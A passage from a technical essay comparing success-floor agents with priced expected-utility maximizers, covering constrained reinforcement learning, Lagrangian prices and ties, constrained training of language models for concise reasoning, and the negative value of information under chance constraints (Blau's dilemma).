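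A harvest example in the SatisfIA summary shows the reason for this advice. An agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. Hoping for moderate behaviour, the project tried a score that penalizes targets near the feasible limits. An agent that minimizes this score picks the maximum of six apples on each of the first two days. If a similar score penalizes extreme daily harvests instead, the agent picks nothing for four days and then has to pick six on each of the last two. Both scores cover only the next step, and minimizing either one produces the extremes it was meant to prevent.

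It is less clear how much the randomness itself helps. Dima and colleagues consider it a useful safety measure because an action chosen at random is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. But in the SatisfIA sequence, Heitzig warns that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for randomness alone to avoid them, so the agent also needs safety criteria.

The programme's newer work brings back an objective function. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an AI system that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without needing to know which goals they have. For each possible goal, the system estimates the probability that a person could reach it, raises that probability to an exponent greater than 1, and adds the results. The person's power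 is the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

With an exponent of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, or one bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits. So this measure, like a success floor, isn't linear in probability. Heitzig and Potham compare it to theories of choice that depart from expected utility, and chose an exponent above 1 to give the system a reason to reduce uncertainty.

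The system maximizes only softly. It assigns each action a loss and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the loss raised to the power −β. If one action has half the loss of another, the system chooses it four times as often when β is 2. As β grows, the system approaches a full maximizer. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite to avoid the risks of optimizing too hard.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the measure from axioms. One requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one count as an improvement. They analyze simplified situations and argue from these that such a system would have reason to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave experiments to a companion paper.

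Neither design is a floor-keeping agent. An aspiration-based agent keeps its totals within a range and doesn't minimize anything. The power-based system has no floor and often takes an action that isn't the best by its own measure. The floor-keeping agent has a limited goal, like the aspiration-based agent, but it searches for the lowest cost as thoroughly as any maximizer.

### Replies to the argument

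Someone who regards the floor-keeping agent as a maximizer can accept the reversal and reply that the agent still maximizes something, though not something linear in probability. SatisfIA's own definitions support this reply. Under them, an agent is a maximizer if it uses an optimization algorithm to find the action with the highest expected value of an objective function, or the highest value of some other summary of the predicted outcomes. The definitions also allow utility functions that follow theories other than expected utility. The floor-keeping agent comes very close to this description because it takes the top plan in its ranking.

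Under that reply, the word still applies but loses most of its information. The worker example shows that arguments about expected-utility maximizers don't automatically apply to such an agent. Worries about a thorough search for the lowest cost still apply, because they don't assume independence.

Another reply, based on the coherence argument, treats the robot's violation of independence as a defect that a capable agent would get rid of. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, calls three of the four axioms behind expected utility relatively uncontroversial and says that expected utility depends mostly on the fourth, independence.

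A trader could exploit this violation. While the worker may still come, the robot will pay a small fee to swap the reliable plan for the cheap one. If the worker doesn't come and the robot applies its floor afresh, it will pay another fee to swap back, so it will have paid twice to end up with the plan it started with. A robot that stuck to its first choice would pay only the first fee.

Many people break independence too. They prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million replaced, in both options, by an 89 percent chance of nothing. This is the Allais paradox, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*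 (2024) cites it to show that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. It is disputed whether these people are making a mistake, so their choices don't show that the robot isn't making one.

Whether the robot's reversal is a fault depends on what its floor is for. If a manager has promised that 90 percent of all parcels will arrive, the parcels the worker carries count too, and the lower-cost plan meets that target at a fifth of the expected cost. But if the floor is meant to protect each customer whose parcel the robot handles, the worker's deliveries don't help those customers, whose parcels now arrive only 85 percent of the time.

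## Whether one fixed price reproduces the agent's behaviour

The worker example needed two problems to distinguish a floor-keeping agent from a maximizer. Within one finite problem, any floor the agent can meet has a matching price, as long as the agent may mix plans. An observer only needs the agent's plan to be among the best at that price. But a designer who wants to give the agent that price instead of the floor needs every plan that is best there to meet the floor at the least cost, because the agent may choose any of them.

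### Ties at the matching price

For a floor of 0.97, the careful plan, the exhaustive plan and every mix of the two are tied at the matching price of 150. The floor-keeping agent chooses between the two plans by a fair coin toss, at an average cost of 7. A priced agent might do the same, but it might also always take the careful plan, which falls short of the floor, or always take the exhaustive plan, which costs 10.

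At a price of 149 the agent always takes the careful plan, and at 151 it always takes the exhaustive one, so no price makes the even mix its single best choice. The same problem arises at every floor in the example except 0, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. Those four fall on corners of the frontier, where some price does make one plan the single best choice.

Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an even smaller example. An agent is on the left or on the right. On the left it can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. It earns 1 for moving right or staying on the right, and 0 for staying on the left. A second reward is the same except that moving right earns -1, and the agent must keep the average of this second reward at zero or above. Only the first step counts.

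Suppose the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time and then moves right with probability m. Its main reward averages 0.2 + 0.8m and its second reward averages 0.2 − 0.8m. Its best choice within the limit is m = 0.25, which earns a main reward of 0.4. Never moving earns only 0.2, and always moving breaks the limit.

Now add the second reward to the main one at a price of λ. The total is

0.2(1 + λ) + 0.8m(1 − λ).

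Below a price of 1 the agent always moves, and above 1 it never does. At exactly 1, every plan scores 0.4, regardless of m. If the agent starts on the left 60 percent of the time instead, it should move two thirds of the time, but the matching price is still 1, so the price does not determine how often the agent should move.

Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to expect the right price alone to solve the constrained problem. With a fixed price, the problem becomes an ordinary decision problem with a single reward, which always has a best plan that involves no randomness. If solving the priced problem were enough, such a plan would also solve the constrained problem, but in the two-state example no plan without randomness does.

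He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, so knowing the opponent's strategy doesn't help a player choose. But a player who always picks rock gives the opponent a reason to switch to paper. Only a player who also picks each option a third of the time gives the opponent no reason to change.

The four plans fit this comparison. Suppose the agent pays the price for each unit of success below 0.97 and collects it for each unit above, while an opponent sets the price to make the agent's total cost as high as possible.

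| Plan | Total at a price of 150 | Opponent's best response | Total after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 + 3 = 7 | Raise the price without limit | Grows without limit |
| Exhaustive | 10 − 3 = 7 | Cut the price to zero | 10 |
| Even mix | 7 | None | 7 |

All three cost the same at a price of 150, but only the even mix still costs 7 when the opponent can change the price. The agent needs to know the floor as well as the price to find that mix.

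### When the agent can't mix plans

A designer may not want an agent that randomizes its choices. Szepesvári notes that it is hard to get people to accept randomness in many applications, such as websites and self-driving cars, because it makes decisions harder to explain and account for. But banning randomness can make planning harder. In problems that involve a sequence of decisions, even checking whether any plan without randomness meets the constraints is NP-hard, so it may take impractically long.

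At a floor of 0.97, an agent that can't mix has to take the exhaustive plan, which produces the duality gap of 3 calculated earlier. Despite the gap, every price above 150 selects the exhaustive plan. The ban on mixing makes the agent's choice easier to reproduce with a price, because the exhaustive plan is on a corner of the frontier and the even mix isn't.

Other choices can't be reproduced by any fixed price. If we add an intermediate plan that succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 3.5, an agent with a floor of 0.90 that can't mix plans will choose it, because the basic plan misses the floor and the careful plan costs 4. A priced agent prefers the intermediate plan to the basic one only if the extra 0.10 of success is worth more than the extra 2.5 in cost, which requires a price above 25. It prefers the intermediate plan to the careful one only if the last 0.05 of success is worth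 less than the extra 0.5 in cost, which requires a price below 10.

| Price | Basic | Intermediate | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 14.5 | 15 |
| 25 | 19 | 19 | 19.75 |

The intermediate plan comes closest to being chosen at a price of 20, where it scores half a unit lower than both of the others. An agent that could choose between plans at random would never use it, because taking the basic plan a third of the time and the careful plan otherwise also succeeds 90 percent of the time, at a lower average cost of 3. The intermediate plan therefore lies above the frontier, and a priced agent only chooses plans on the frontier.

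A more elaborate utility function can still explain the choice. Suppose each plan's cost is the same on every run, success is worth 40, and any run that costs more than 3.5 incurs a surcharge of 3. The intermediate plan then scores 32.5, the basic and careful plans score 31 each, and the exhaustive plan scores 26.6. So the agent is still a maximizer in the sense that some utility function fits its choice in this problem. But the only reason to include the surcharge is to fit that choice. If the designer raised the floor to 0.95, the agent would take the careful plan, and this utility function would no longer fit.

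### Training with a moving price

A designer usually doesn't know the matching price. The common solution is primal-dual training, which searches for the policy and the price together. Each round improves the policy at the current price, using any standard reinforcement learning method, and then measures how often the policy succeeds. It then updates the price by the rule given earlier, raising it if the success rate is below the floor and lowering it if the rate is above.

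Suppose an agent learns to choose among the original four plans with a floor of 0.97, and each round changes the price by 100 times the shortfall. If the price starts at 101, the agent uses the careful plan and misses the floor by 0.02, so the price goes up by 2. After 25 rounds the price reaches 151 and the agent switches to the exhaustive plan. The agent now exceeds the floor by 0.02, so the price drops to 149 and the agent switches back, and it keeps alternating from then on. Its success rate averages 0.97, exactly as the floor requires, and its cost averages 7. But when the designer stops training, the agent is left with either the careful plan or the exhaustive one.

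Szepesvári argues that it matters how fast the price changes relative to the policy. In a simulation, an agent chooses between an action that costs 1 and one that costs nothing, and must take the costly one at least half the time. When the price changes much faster than the policy, the probability of taking the costly action settles at one half after some slow oscillation. When the price changes more slowly, the probability keeps swinging between 0 and 1. He says nearly all the papers that use two speeds make the price the slower one. He adds that he hasn't seen a complete proof that his own arrangement, with the faster price, works.

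In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show how easily this problem arises. Their agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

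Suppose a step at the base is worth 1 and a step in each region is worth that region's price. If both prices are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. If one region's price is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. The only other case of interest is when both prices are exactly 1. Every place is then worth the same, so every policy is optimal, including the right one.

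Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the agent keep adjusting the prices after training. During training, the policy takes the prices as an extra input, and the agent learns the best policy for each of many prices. In use, the agent acts on the current prices and updates them by comparing its record with the requirements. Each region's price then tracks how far behind the agent is there, and the agent returns to the region when the deficit is large enough.

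If some policy can exceed all the requirements, the agent's long-run averages provably meet them with probability 1. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the size of the price updates. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

Giving the agent the prices as inputs also lets it respond faster when they change. With ordinary primal-dual training on the monitoring problem, one region's price passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do at the higher price.

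A delivery robot of this kind with a success floor of 0.97 would raise its price after a failed delivery and lower it slightly after a successful one. About 32 successes would cancel out one failure. The robot would meet its floor over a long series of deliveries, but only because its price kept changing. The guarantee covers the average, so a customer who sends one parcel isn't guaranteed a 97 percent chance of delivery.

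### Getting the last policy right

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, look for a way to make training settle on one good policy, so that the designer can stop it. They adopt Szepesvári's phrase "scalarization fallacy" and note that standard methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the solution, not that training settles on one policy. This average is of little use for neural networks, because averaging several networks' weights doesn't give a network that averages their behaviour.

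One of their experiments trains a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Progress looks smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternates between walking normally, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which keeps to the limit but doesn't move it forward.

Their method, ReLOAD, damps the oscillation by changing how training uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the objective fastest. At each step, it doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. Both the policy and the price need this correction, since correcting only one can leave them circling the solution. With ReLOAD, the walker learns to walk on its knees, which satisfies both requirements. They prove that the method converges when the agent can represent every policy exactly, but they have no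 such proof for neural networks.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a fixed price on control tasks chosen because standard training oscillates on them. They averaged the final prices from several standard runs and trained new agents at that average. ReLOAD scored higher than these agents on every task. The average may have missed the true price, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of ties. But a price slightly off the matching value can push an agent to one extreme, as it does at 149, where the agent takes only the careful plan, so estimation errors and ties cause similar trouble in practice.

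A fixed price can work when the limit is close to the most or least that the agent can achieve. In the four-plan example, a floor of 0.99 is the highest that any plan can meet, and every price above 150 selects the exhaustive plan. Moskovitz and colleagues used a standard set of control tasks with limits from earlier work by Calian and colleagues, and found that those limits were extreme and had been selected to avoid oscillation. Good results at such limits are therefore weak evidence about whether a price can replace an intermediate floor.

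### Constrained training since 2025

Recent work mostly uses moving prices so that designers don't have to choose weights by hand. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up using only constraints, with no reward to maximize. For example, each leg had to finish within a millimetre or a thousandth of a radian of its target position, and the robot was never allowed to fall over. Training set a price for each constraint automatically. In simulation, the robot learned to stand, while policies trained on five hand-designed rewards didn't reach the target pose.

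Ishihara and colleagues had difficulty finding a reward that worked, but they don't claim that none could have. Most of their limits are extreme, including a zero probability of falling, so a suitable set of fixed prices may well exist.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that must cope with corrupted sensor readings. Existing methods add a robustness term to the training objective, and designers find its weight by trial and error. Andam and colleagues show that this amounts to solving a constrained problem with a fixed price. They instead set a floor on the agent's performance under the worst corruption and let the price adjust during training.

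The constraint can also be on accuracy. The agent in *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses which numerical method to use at each stage of a chemistry simulation. It minimizes computing cost and is penalized only when the error exceeds a set tolerance. The price of a violation depends on how large violations have been on average.

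In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found a way that the price in the training code can differ from the price the agent responds to. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

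To add constraints, Girgis and colleagues divide each reward and penalty by its own spread before combining them. The more obvious method is to combine them at their current prices first, then divide by the spread of the total. That spread depends on the prices, so changing one price also changes how much every other part of the objective counts.

They compared the two versions in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal while spending at most 1 percent of its time on lava and at most 1 percent low on battery. When they combined the parts first, the agent avoided both almost completely from early in training, even though the prices were low. When they scaled each part separately, both rates rose toward the 1 percent limit. A binding constraint should produce this behaviour, because avoiding lava more than necessary makes the goal harder to reach.

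They also trained a driving model with a target of 99 percent for each of three requirements. On a difficult set of real driving scenes, their version did better than fixed weights but still missed the targets.

| Requirement | Target | Fixed weights tuned by hand | Moving prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 0.99 | 0.932 | 0.957 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.99 | 0.765 | 0.928 |
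| Driving in the right direction | 0.99 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

The overall driving score was 0.774 with moving prices and 0.623 with the fixed weights, which were a designer's guess. Girgis and colleagues didn't retrain the model with the final prices held constant, so we can't tell whether moving prices also beat the best fixed prices.

### Language models with an accuracy floor

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at far greater length than they need. Every token, or fragment of a word, takes computing time, so a designer can ask for the shortest reasoning that still gives the right answer often enough. This is a floor-keeping problem with correct answers as success and length as cost.

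Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, train models in this way with a floor of 80 percent. They start from primal-dual training but find the usual price updates impractical for language models, because the updates need carefully tuned step sizes and many rounds to settle. In effect, their method uses only two prices on accuracy, one very low and one very high.

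Each question has its own length budget, which starts at 16,000 tokens. If the model got the question right at least 80 percent of the time in the last round, the budget shrinks. Otherwise, it goes back to the maximum. In the main experiment, each cut equals the difference in length between the longest correct answer and the median one. If these are 4,000 and 2,500 tokens long, the budget falls by 1,500. The cuts are therefore larger when correct answers vary more in length.

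For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues report answers 65 percent shorter and accuracy 15 percent higher, averaged over five sets of problems. Since both improved, the original model can't have been on its cost frontier. A shadow price describes how much extra length an agent on the frontier must accept for extra accuracy. A model that can still improve on both doesn't face that trade-off, so we can't infer a shadow price from its behaviour.

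A floor for each question also requires more than one price, since a single price would make the model less accurate on questions where accuracy takes more work. *Every Sample Counts* applies this idea to training on pairs of good and bad responses. The model must give the good response a higher probability than the bad one by a set margin in every pair, and each pair has its own multiplier.

Other designs instead maximize accuracy within a limit on length. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a limit on the average length and raises the penalty on length whenever the model exceeds it. *Leash* (2025) also adjusts the penalty during training. It cut the number of tokens by about 60 percent while preserving accuracy, and training converged faster than with a constant penalty.

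*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same kind of constrained problem but then fixes the price in advance. With β for the limit on cost, the model maximizes the average of

accuracy − λ × cost + λβ.

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect what the model learns. Two designers with different limits but the same λ would train the same model. Although the derivation starts from a constraint, the resulting priced agent has no limit.

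Girgis and colleagues tested their version of GRPO on grade-school maths problems. They minimized answer length and set a floor on correctness that was higher for larger models. They also required the right format and a valid whole number as the answer 99 percent of the time. For comparison, they trained the same models with GDPO, which balances several rewards without setting floors.

| Parameters | Floor | Correct, with floor | Tokens, with floor | Correct, GDPO | Tokens, GDPO |
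|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.712 | 293 | 0.629 | 297 |
| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.802 | 350 | 0.770 | 330 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.887 | 257 | 0.768 | 127 |

The floor made the most difference for the largest model. GDPO halved the length of that model's answers but lowered correctness by 12 percentage points. Girgis and colleagues use the floor to stop the model from shortening its answers at the expense of correctness. They say they don't mean that correctness matters only up to a threshold.

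### What a finished network keeps

The table shows that all three models missed their floors in the final evaluation, though they had met them on the training questions. Girgis and colleagues call the shift small, although the 3-billion-parameter model dropped almost 10 percentage points below its floor. An older constrained method, trained with the same floor of 0.90, fell to 0.642.

The shortfall makes sense because only the training program enforced the floor. It measured how often the model was right, compared that with the floor and adjusted the price, but this stopped when training ended. The finished model doesn't measure its success rate on new questions, so it can't detect that the rate has dropped below 90 percent and that it should reason for longer.

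It doesn't contain the price either, at least not as a readable number. The last price in the training log may be a poor estimate of how the model trades length against correctness. Girgis and colleagues found that the usual scaling distorts the effect of the prices, and they say that even their own version doesn't exactly preserve the original priced objective. In ordinary primal-dual training, the last price may also be above or below the matching value.

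One could test what a model has learned by giving it harder questions and no limit on how long it reasons. A model that had learned to keep a floor of 90 percent would write as much as it needed to stay there. A model that had learned a price would write more only while the extra accuracy was worth the extra tokens. A model that had learned only habits of length would write about as much as before and get more questions wrong. The maths results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because they report one average for each model on one set of questions.

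Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent differs because it keeps both the price and the success floor. Its policy takes the current price as an input, and the rule that updates the price still uses the floor. A designer who wants the floor to apply after training has to build in a similar mechanism, or at least keep measuring the agent's success rate after deployment.

### Would a small change break the ties?

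Someone who thinks a price can replace the floor may object that exact ties are a rare exception, since real costs are never such round numbers and the slightest change to one of them would leave a single best plan. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that when only one policy is best at the matching price, that policy solves the constrained problem and ordinary training approaches it.

This reply works when the frontier is curved. In the inspection example, the robot can spend any amount on checking its route, and each further unit adds less to its chance of success. At a price of 80 in the tidy warehouse, the only optimal success probability is 0.95, so the designer can use the price in place of the floor.

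For the four plans, changing a cost slightly only moves the tie to a different price. If the exhaustive plan costs 10.01 instead of 10, the priced agent at 150 always takes the careful plan and misses a floor of 0.97. If the exhaustive plan costs 9.99, the agent always takes it and overspends. The floor-keeping agent still mixes the two plans evenly in both cases, and the tie returns at the new matching price, 150.25 or 149.75 respectively. Whenever the best plan under a floor has to be random, there is a tie at the matching price, because some non-random plan is always among the best at that price.

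A small bonus for acting at random, which many training methods add, usually to encourage exploration, does break the tie in the right way. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 times the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of randomness that is highest for a fair coin. The bonus is at most 0.007, but with it the agent strictly prefers the even mix at a price of 150.

| Floor | Share of exhaustive plan | Price with the bonus |
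|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25% | 149.73 |
| 0.97 | 50% | 150.00 |
| 0.98 | 75% | 150.27 |

With the bonus, each floor has its own price, but the designer has to set that price to within a fraction of a unit. An error of 1 in either direction would move the agent nearly all the way to the careful plan or the exhaustive one. The price was also meant to support the claim that the agent maximizes expected utility over success and cost, but an agent that strictly prefers a coin toss to either of its outcomes does not.

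When the agent can't toss coins, it chooses the intermediate plan at a floor of 0.90. No price selects that plan, because the price would have to be both above 25 and below 10. Small changes to the costs don't remove this conflict. The plan's own cost would have to fall from 3.5 to below 3 before any price could make it uniquely optimal.

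## What happens when the agent learns something and replans

So far, the agent has mostly chosen a plan once and then carried it out. A robot that learns something on the way can choose again, so its designer has to decide what the success floor applies to.

A whole-plan floor requires the agent's plan, judged from the start, to succeed with probability at least p on average over everything the agent might learn. The agent may therefore do worse than p in some cases if it does better in others. A reapplied floor applies to the rest of the task each time the agent learns something. The agent recalculates its chance of success and looks for the lowest-cost way to continue that still succeeds with probability at least p. When there is nothing to learn, the two floors lead to the same choice.

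### An easy world or a hard one

Suppose the robot's task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the robot has two plans.

| Plan | Cost | Success if easy | Success if hard | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Heavy | 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |

With a floor of 0.90 and no further information, the robot takes the light plan, which meets the floor exactly at a cost of 1.

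Now suppose the robot learns which world it is in before it chooses, and the floor is then reapplied. If the world is easy, the robot still takes the light plan. If the world is hard, the light plan succeeds only 81 percent of the time, so the robot has to take the heavy plan. Its expected cost is half of 1 plus half of 20, or 10.5. A robot that foresees this would accept up to 9.5 in added cost to avoid finding out which world it is in.

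The extra cost of 9.5 raises the overall success probability from 0.90 to 0.945. But an agent that only has to meet a success floor puts no value on success above it, so for this robot the information only increases the cost.

With a whole-plan floor, the robot takes the light plan even after learning that the world is hard. It succeeds 81 percent of the time in the hard world and 99 percent of the time in the easy one, for an average of 90 percent, and its cost is still 1. Free information never raises its expected cost, because the plan it would have followed without the information is still available and still meets the floor.

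Information can also save it money. To meet a floor of 0.92 without knowing the state of the world, the robot has to use the heavy plan 44 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 9.4. If it knows the state, it can keep the heavy plan for the hard world, where it does some good, and use it in 44 percent of those cases. That brings the expected cost down to 5.2. (Under a reapplied floor of 0.92, no plan is good enough in the hard world.)

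### What a priced agent would pay to know

A priced agent in the hard world takes the heavy plan only if the extra 0.09 of success is worth more than the extra 19 in cost, which requires a price above about 211. If it doesn't know whether it is in the hard world, the heavy plan adds only 0.045 on average, so the price has to exceed about 422.

| Price | Choice without information | Score | Choice with information | Score | Value of information |
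|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Light | 89 | Light in both worlds | 89 | 0 |
| 300 | Light | 269 | Heavy only if hard | 273 | 4 |
| 500 | Heavy | 452.5 | Heavy only if hard | 462 | 9.5 |

The value is never negative, for the same reason as with the whole-plan floor. The agent can always ignore what it learns.

An agent that prices success at 300 chooses the same plans as the robot with the reapplied floor. Both take the light plan when they don't know the state or know that the world is easy, and the heavy plan when they know it is hard. But the priced agent would pay 4 to learn the state, while the robot would pay 9.5 to avoid learning it. The priced agent values the additional 4.5 percentage points of success at 13.5, which exceeds the additional cost of 9.5. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish the robot from a priced agent by its choice of plans alone, but could by seeing it turn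 down free information.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a similar condition for agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Free information can't harm such an agent if it can follow a policy that ignores the signal, but can harm it if it has to act on the signal. A reapplied floor takes away the option of ignoring the signal, because once the robot knows that the world is hard, the light plan is no longer acceptable.

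### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, in chance-constrained programming. They use two measures of what information is worth. The value of perfect information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do after learning the uncertain quantity exactly. The value of sample information is how much better they expect to do after seeing a sample, which gives only partial evidence. For an expected-utility maximizer, neither value is negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as a sample.

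*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example with a chance constraint in which perfect and imperfect information both have negative value, and perfect information is worse. The robot with the reapplied floor shows the same pattern. Suppose it gets a forecast of the state that is right 80 percent of the time. After a forecast of "easy", the light plan succeeds with probability 0.954, which meets the floor of 0.90. After a forecast of "hard", the light plan succeeds with probability 0.846, so the robot has to use the heavy plan three quarters of the time to reach 0.90.

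| Accuracy of the forecast | Expected cost | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.2 | −3.2 |
| 80% | 8.1 | −7.1 |
| 100% | 10.5 | −9.5 |

The better the forecast, the more the robot would pay to avoid it.

Blau's constraint must also apply after the information arrives. If it applied to the whole plan, the decision-maker could ignore the information and do no worse than before, so the information's value couldn't be negative.

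Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They split the dilemma into two parts, the negative values and the ranking of perfect information below a sample. They also complained that Blau raised wider objections about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics without developing them in detail.

A decade later, in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) considered a decision-maker who knows the general form of a probability distribution but not its parameters, and who can observe a random sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for models with recourse, then obtained similar results for chance constraints by using a utility function, and information had no anomalous value in that formulation.

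LaValle concluded that Blau's example still stood, because of the lack of equivalence described earlier. Jagannathan disputes one of LaValle's reasons with a counterexample, but it is hard to see how a problem with a utility function and one with a chance constraint could be equivalent in the sense that matters here. If information has negative value in one and never in the other, a decision-maker choosing whether to look will choose differently in the two problems. The priced agent at 300 and the robot with the reapplied floor differ in this way, although they use the same plan in each situation.

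Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) re-examined both the equivalence and the odd value of information. It used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain what information is worth within chance-constrained programming.

Bordley and Pollock (2008) were still addressing the dilemma twenty years later in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*. They describe it as a case where a better-informed engineer may deliver a design with a worse expected result. They propose treating cost as one more requirement, with an uncertain target, and maximizing the probability of meeting all the requirements. If q is the probability that a cost of 20 is acceptable, and a cost of 1 always is, the robot in the hard world compares 0.90q with 0.81 and takes the heavy plan when q is above 0.9. This is expected utility in a form that engineers may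 find easier to use, so the dilemma can't arise, but the method no longer enforces a success floor.

### Why the robot would rather not look

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, attributes the robot's reluctance to a violation of independence, the condition that the robot in the worker example broke. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. If it learns the result before choosing between A and B, it will take B whenever it has the choice. It then ends up with the gamble between B and C, which it liked less, so it would rather choose without knowing the result.

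In the easy-or-hard example, A is the light plan in the hard world, B is the heavy plan there, and the third thing is the light plan in the easy world. The robot prefers B to A when each is offered alone, because A is below the floor, but it prefers the gamble with A to the gamble with B, because the gamble with A meets the floor at lower cost.

Wakker proves that an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence, given the other usual conditions for expected utility. He would like every theory of rational choice to imply that agents never decline free information, and he offers the result as an argument for independence.

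An agent with a whole-plan floor seems to be a counterexample, since it violates independence but never has a reason to decline free information. But Wakker assumes that the agent can't settle its later choice in advance and will take whatever it prefers when the time comes. He allows that the agent might have liked to commit to A at the start if it could. The robot with the whole-plan floor does commit, because it continues with the light plan in the hard world even though that plan would miss the floor if judged on its own.

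### Why a plan made at a fixed price stays optimal

A priced agent needs no such commitment. Suppose a plan maximizes λP(π) − C(π), and the agent reaches situation h with probability r > 0 when it follows the plan. If another way of continuing from h were worth Δ more at the price λ, the agent could have included it in the plan and scored rΔ more overall. That is impossible because the plan already had the highest score. So the rest of the plan is still the best one at h, at the same price. Costs the agent has already incurred don't matter, since they are the same for every way of continuing.

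This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and most step-by-step planning methods depend on it. Researchers also call the property time consistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given everything that has happened so far, the rest of the policy is optimal.

The argument works because the score is an average over situations, so the agent can improve its plan for each situation separately. With a whole-plan floor, whether a continuation is allowed depends on how well the agent would do in other situations. The light plan is acceptable in the hard world only because the robot would have succeeded 99 percent of the time in the easy one.

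Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the best plan under a constraint of this kind can violate Bellman's principle even when it is the only best plan. Chong, Miller and Adaska work through Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The agent may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, it lands by chance in a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between a safe action that earns 10 per step and a riskier one that earns 20 per step but puts it in bad states 10 percent of the time.

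The riskier action gives an average risk of 15 percent when judged from the start, so the agent has to plan on the safe one. But an agent that started at the point of choice would take the riskier action, because its risk from there is 10 percent, which is within the limit. Haviv found it strange that a region the agent can no longer enter should affect what it does now.

### Carrying the floor forward

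Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal at the later point if the limit changes to reflect what happens elsewhere. In Haviv's example, the bad region uses up so much of the allowance that only 5 percent is left at the point of choice, so the safe action is again the right one.

The same calculation works for a success floor. If the agent reaches a situation with probability r, and succeeds with probability Q in all the other cases taken together, the floor that remains is

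(p − (1 − r)Q) / r.

In the hard world, this is (0.90 − 0.5 × 0.99)/0.5 = 0.81, which the light plan meets exactly. In the easy world, it is 0.99.

Chong and colleagues also prove that if a constrained plan is optimal at some price, and their other conditions for optimality hold, it satisfies Bellman's equation at that price in every state it can reach. The price therefore stays the same as the agent learns, even though the floor changes. With an initial floor of 0.90, the light plan is optimal in both worlds at any price up to 211. If the agent instead reapplies the 0.90 floor in each world, the price is zero in the easy world, where the floor adds no cost, and at least 211 in the hard world.

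When several plans score the same at the price, the agent needs the remaining floor to choose between them. For example, with a whole-plan floor of 0.92, the price is 211, and the light and heavy plans tie in the hard world. The remaining floor in that world is 0.85, which the robot meets by using the heavy plan 44 percent of the time.

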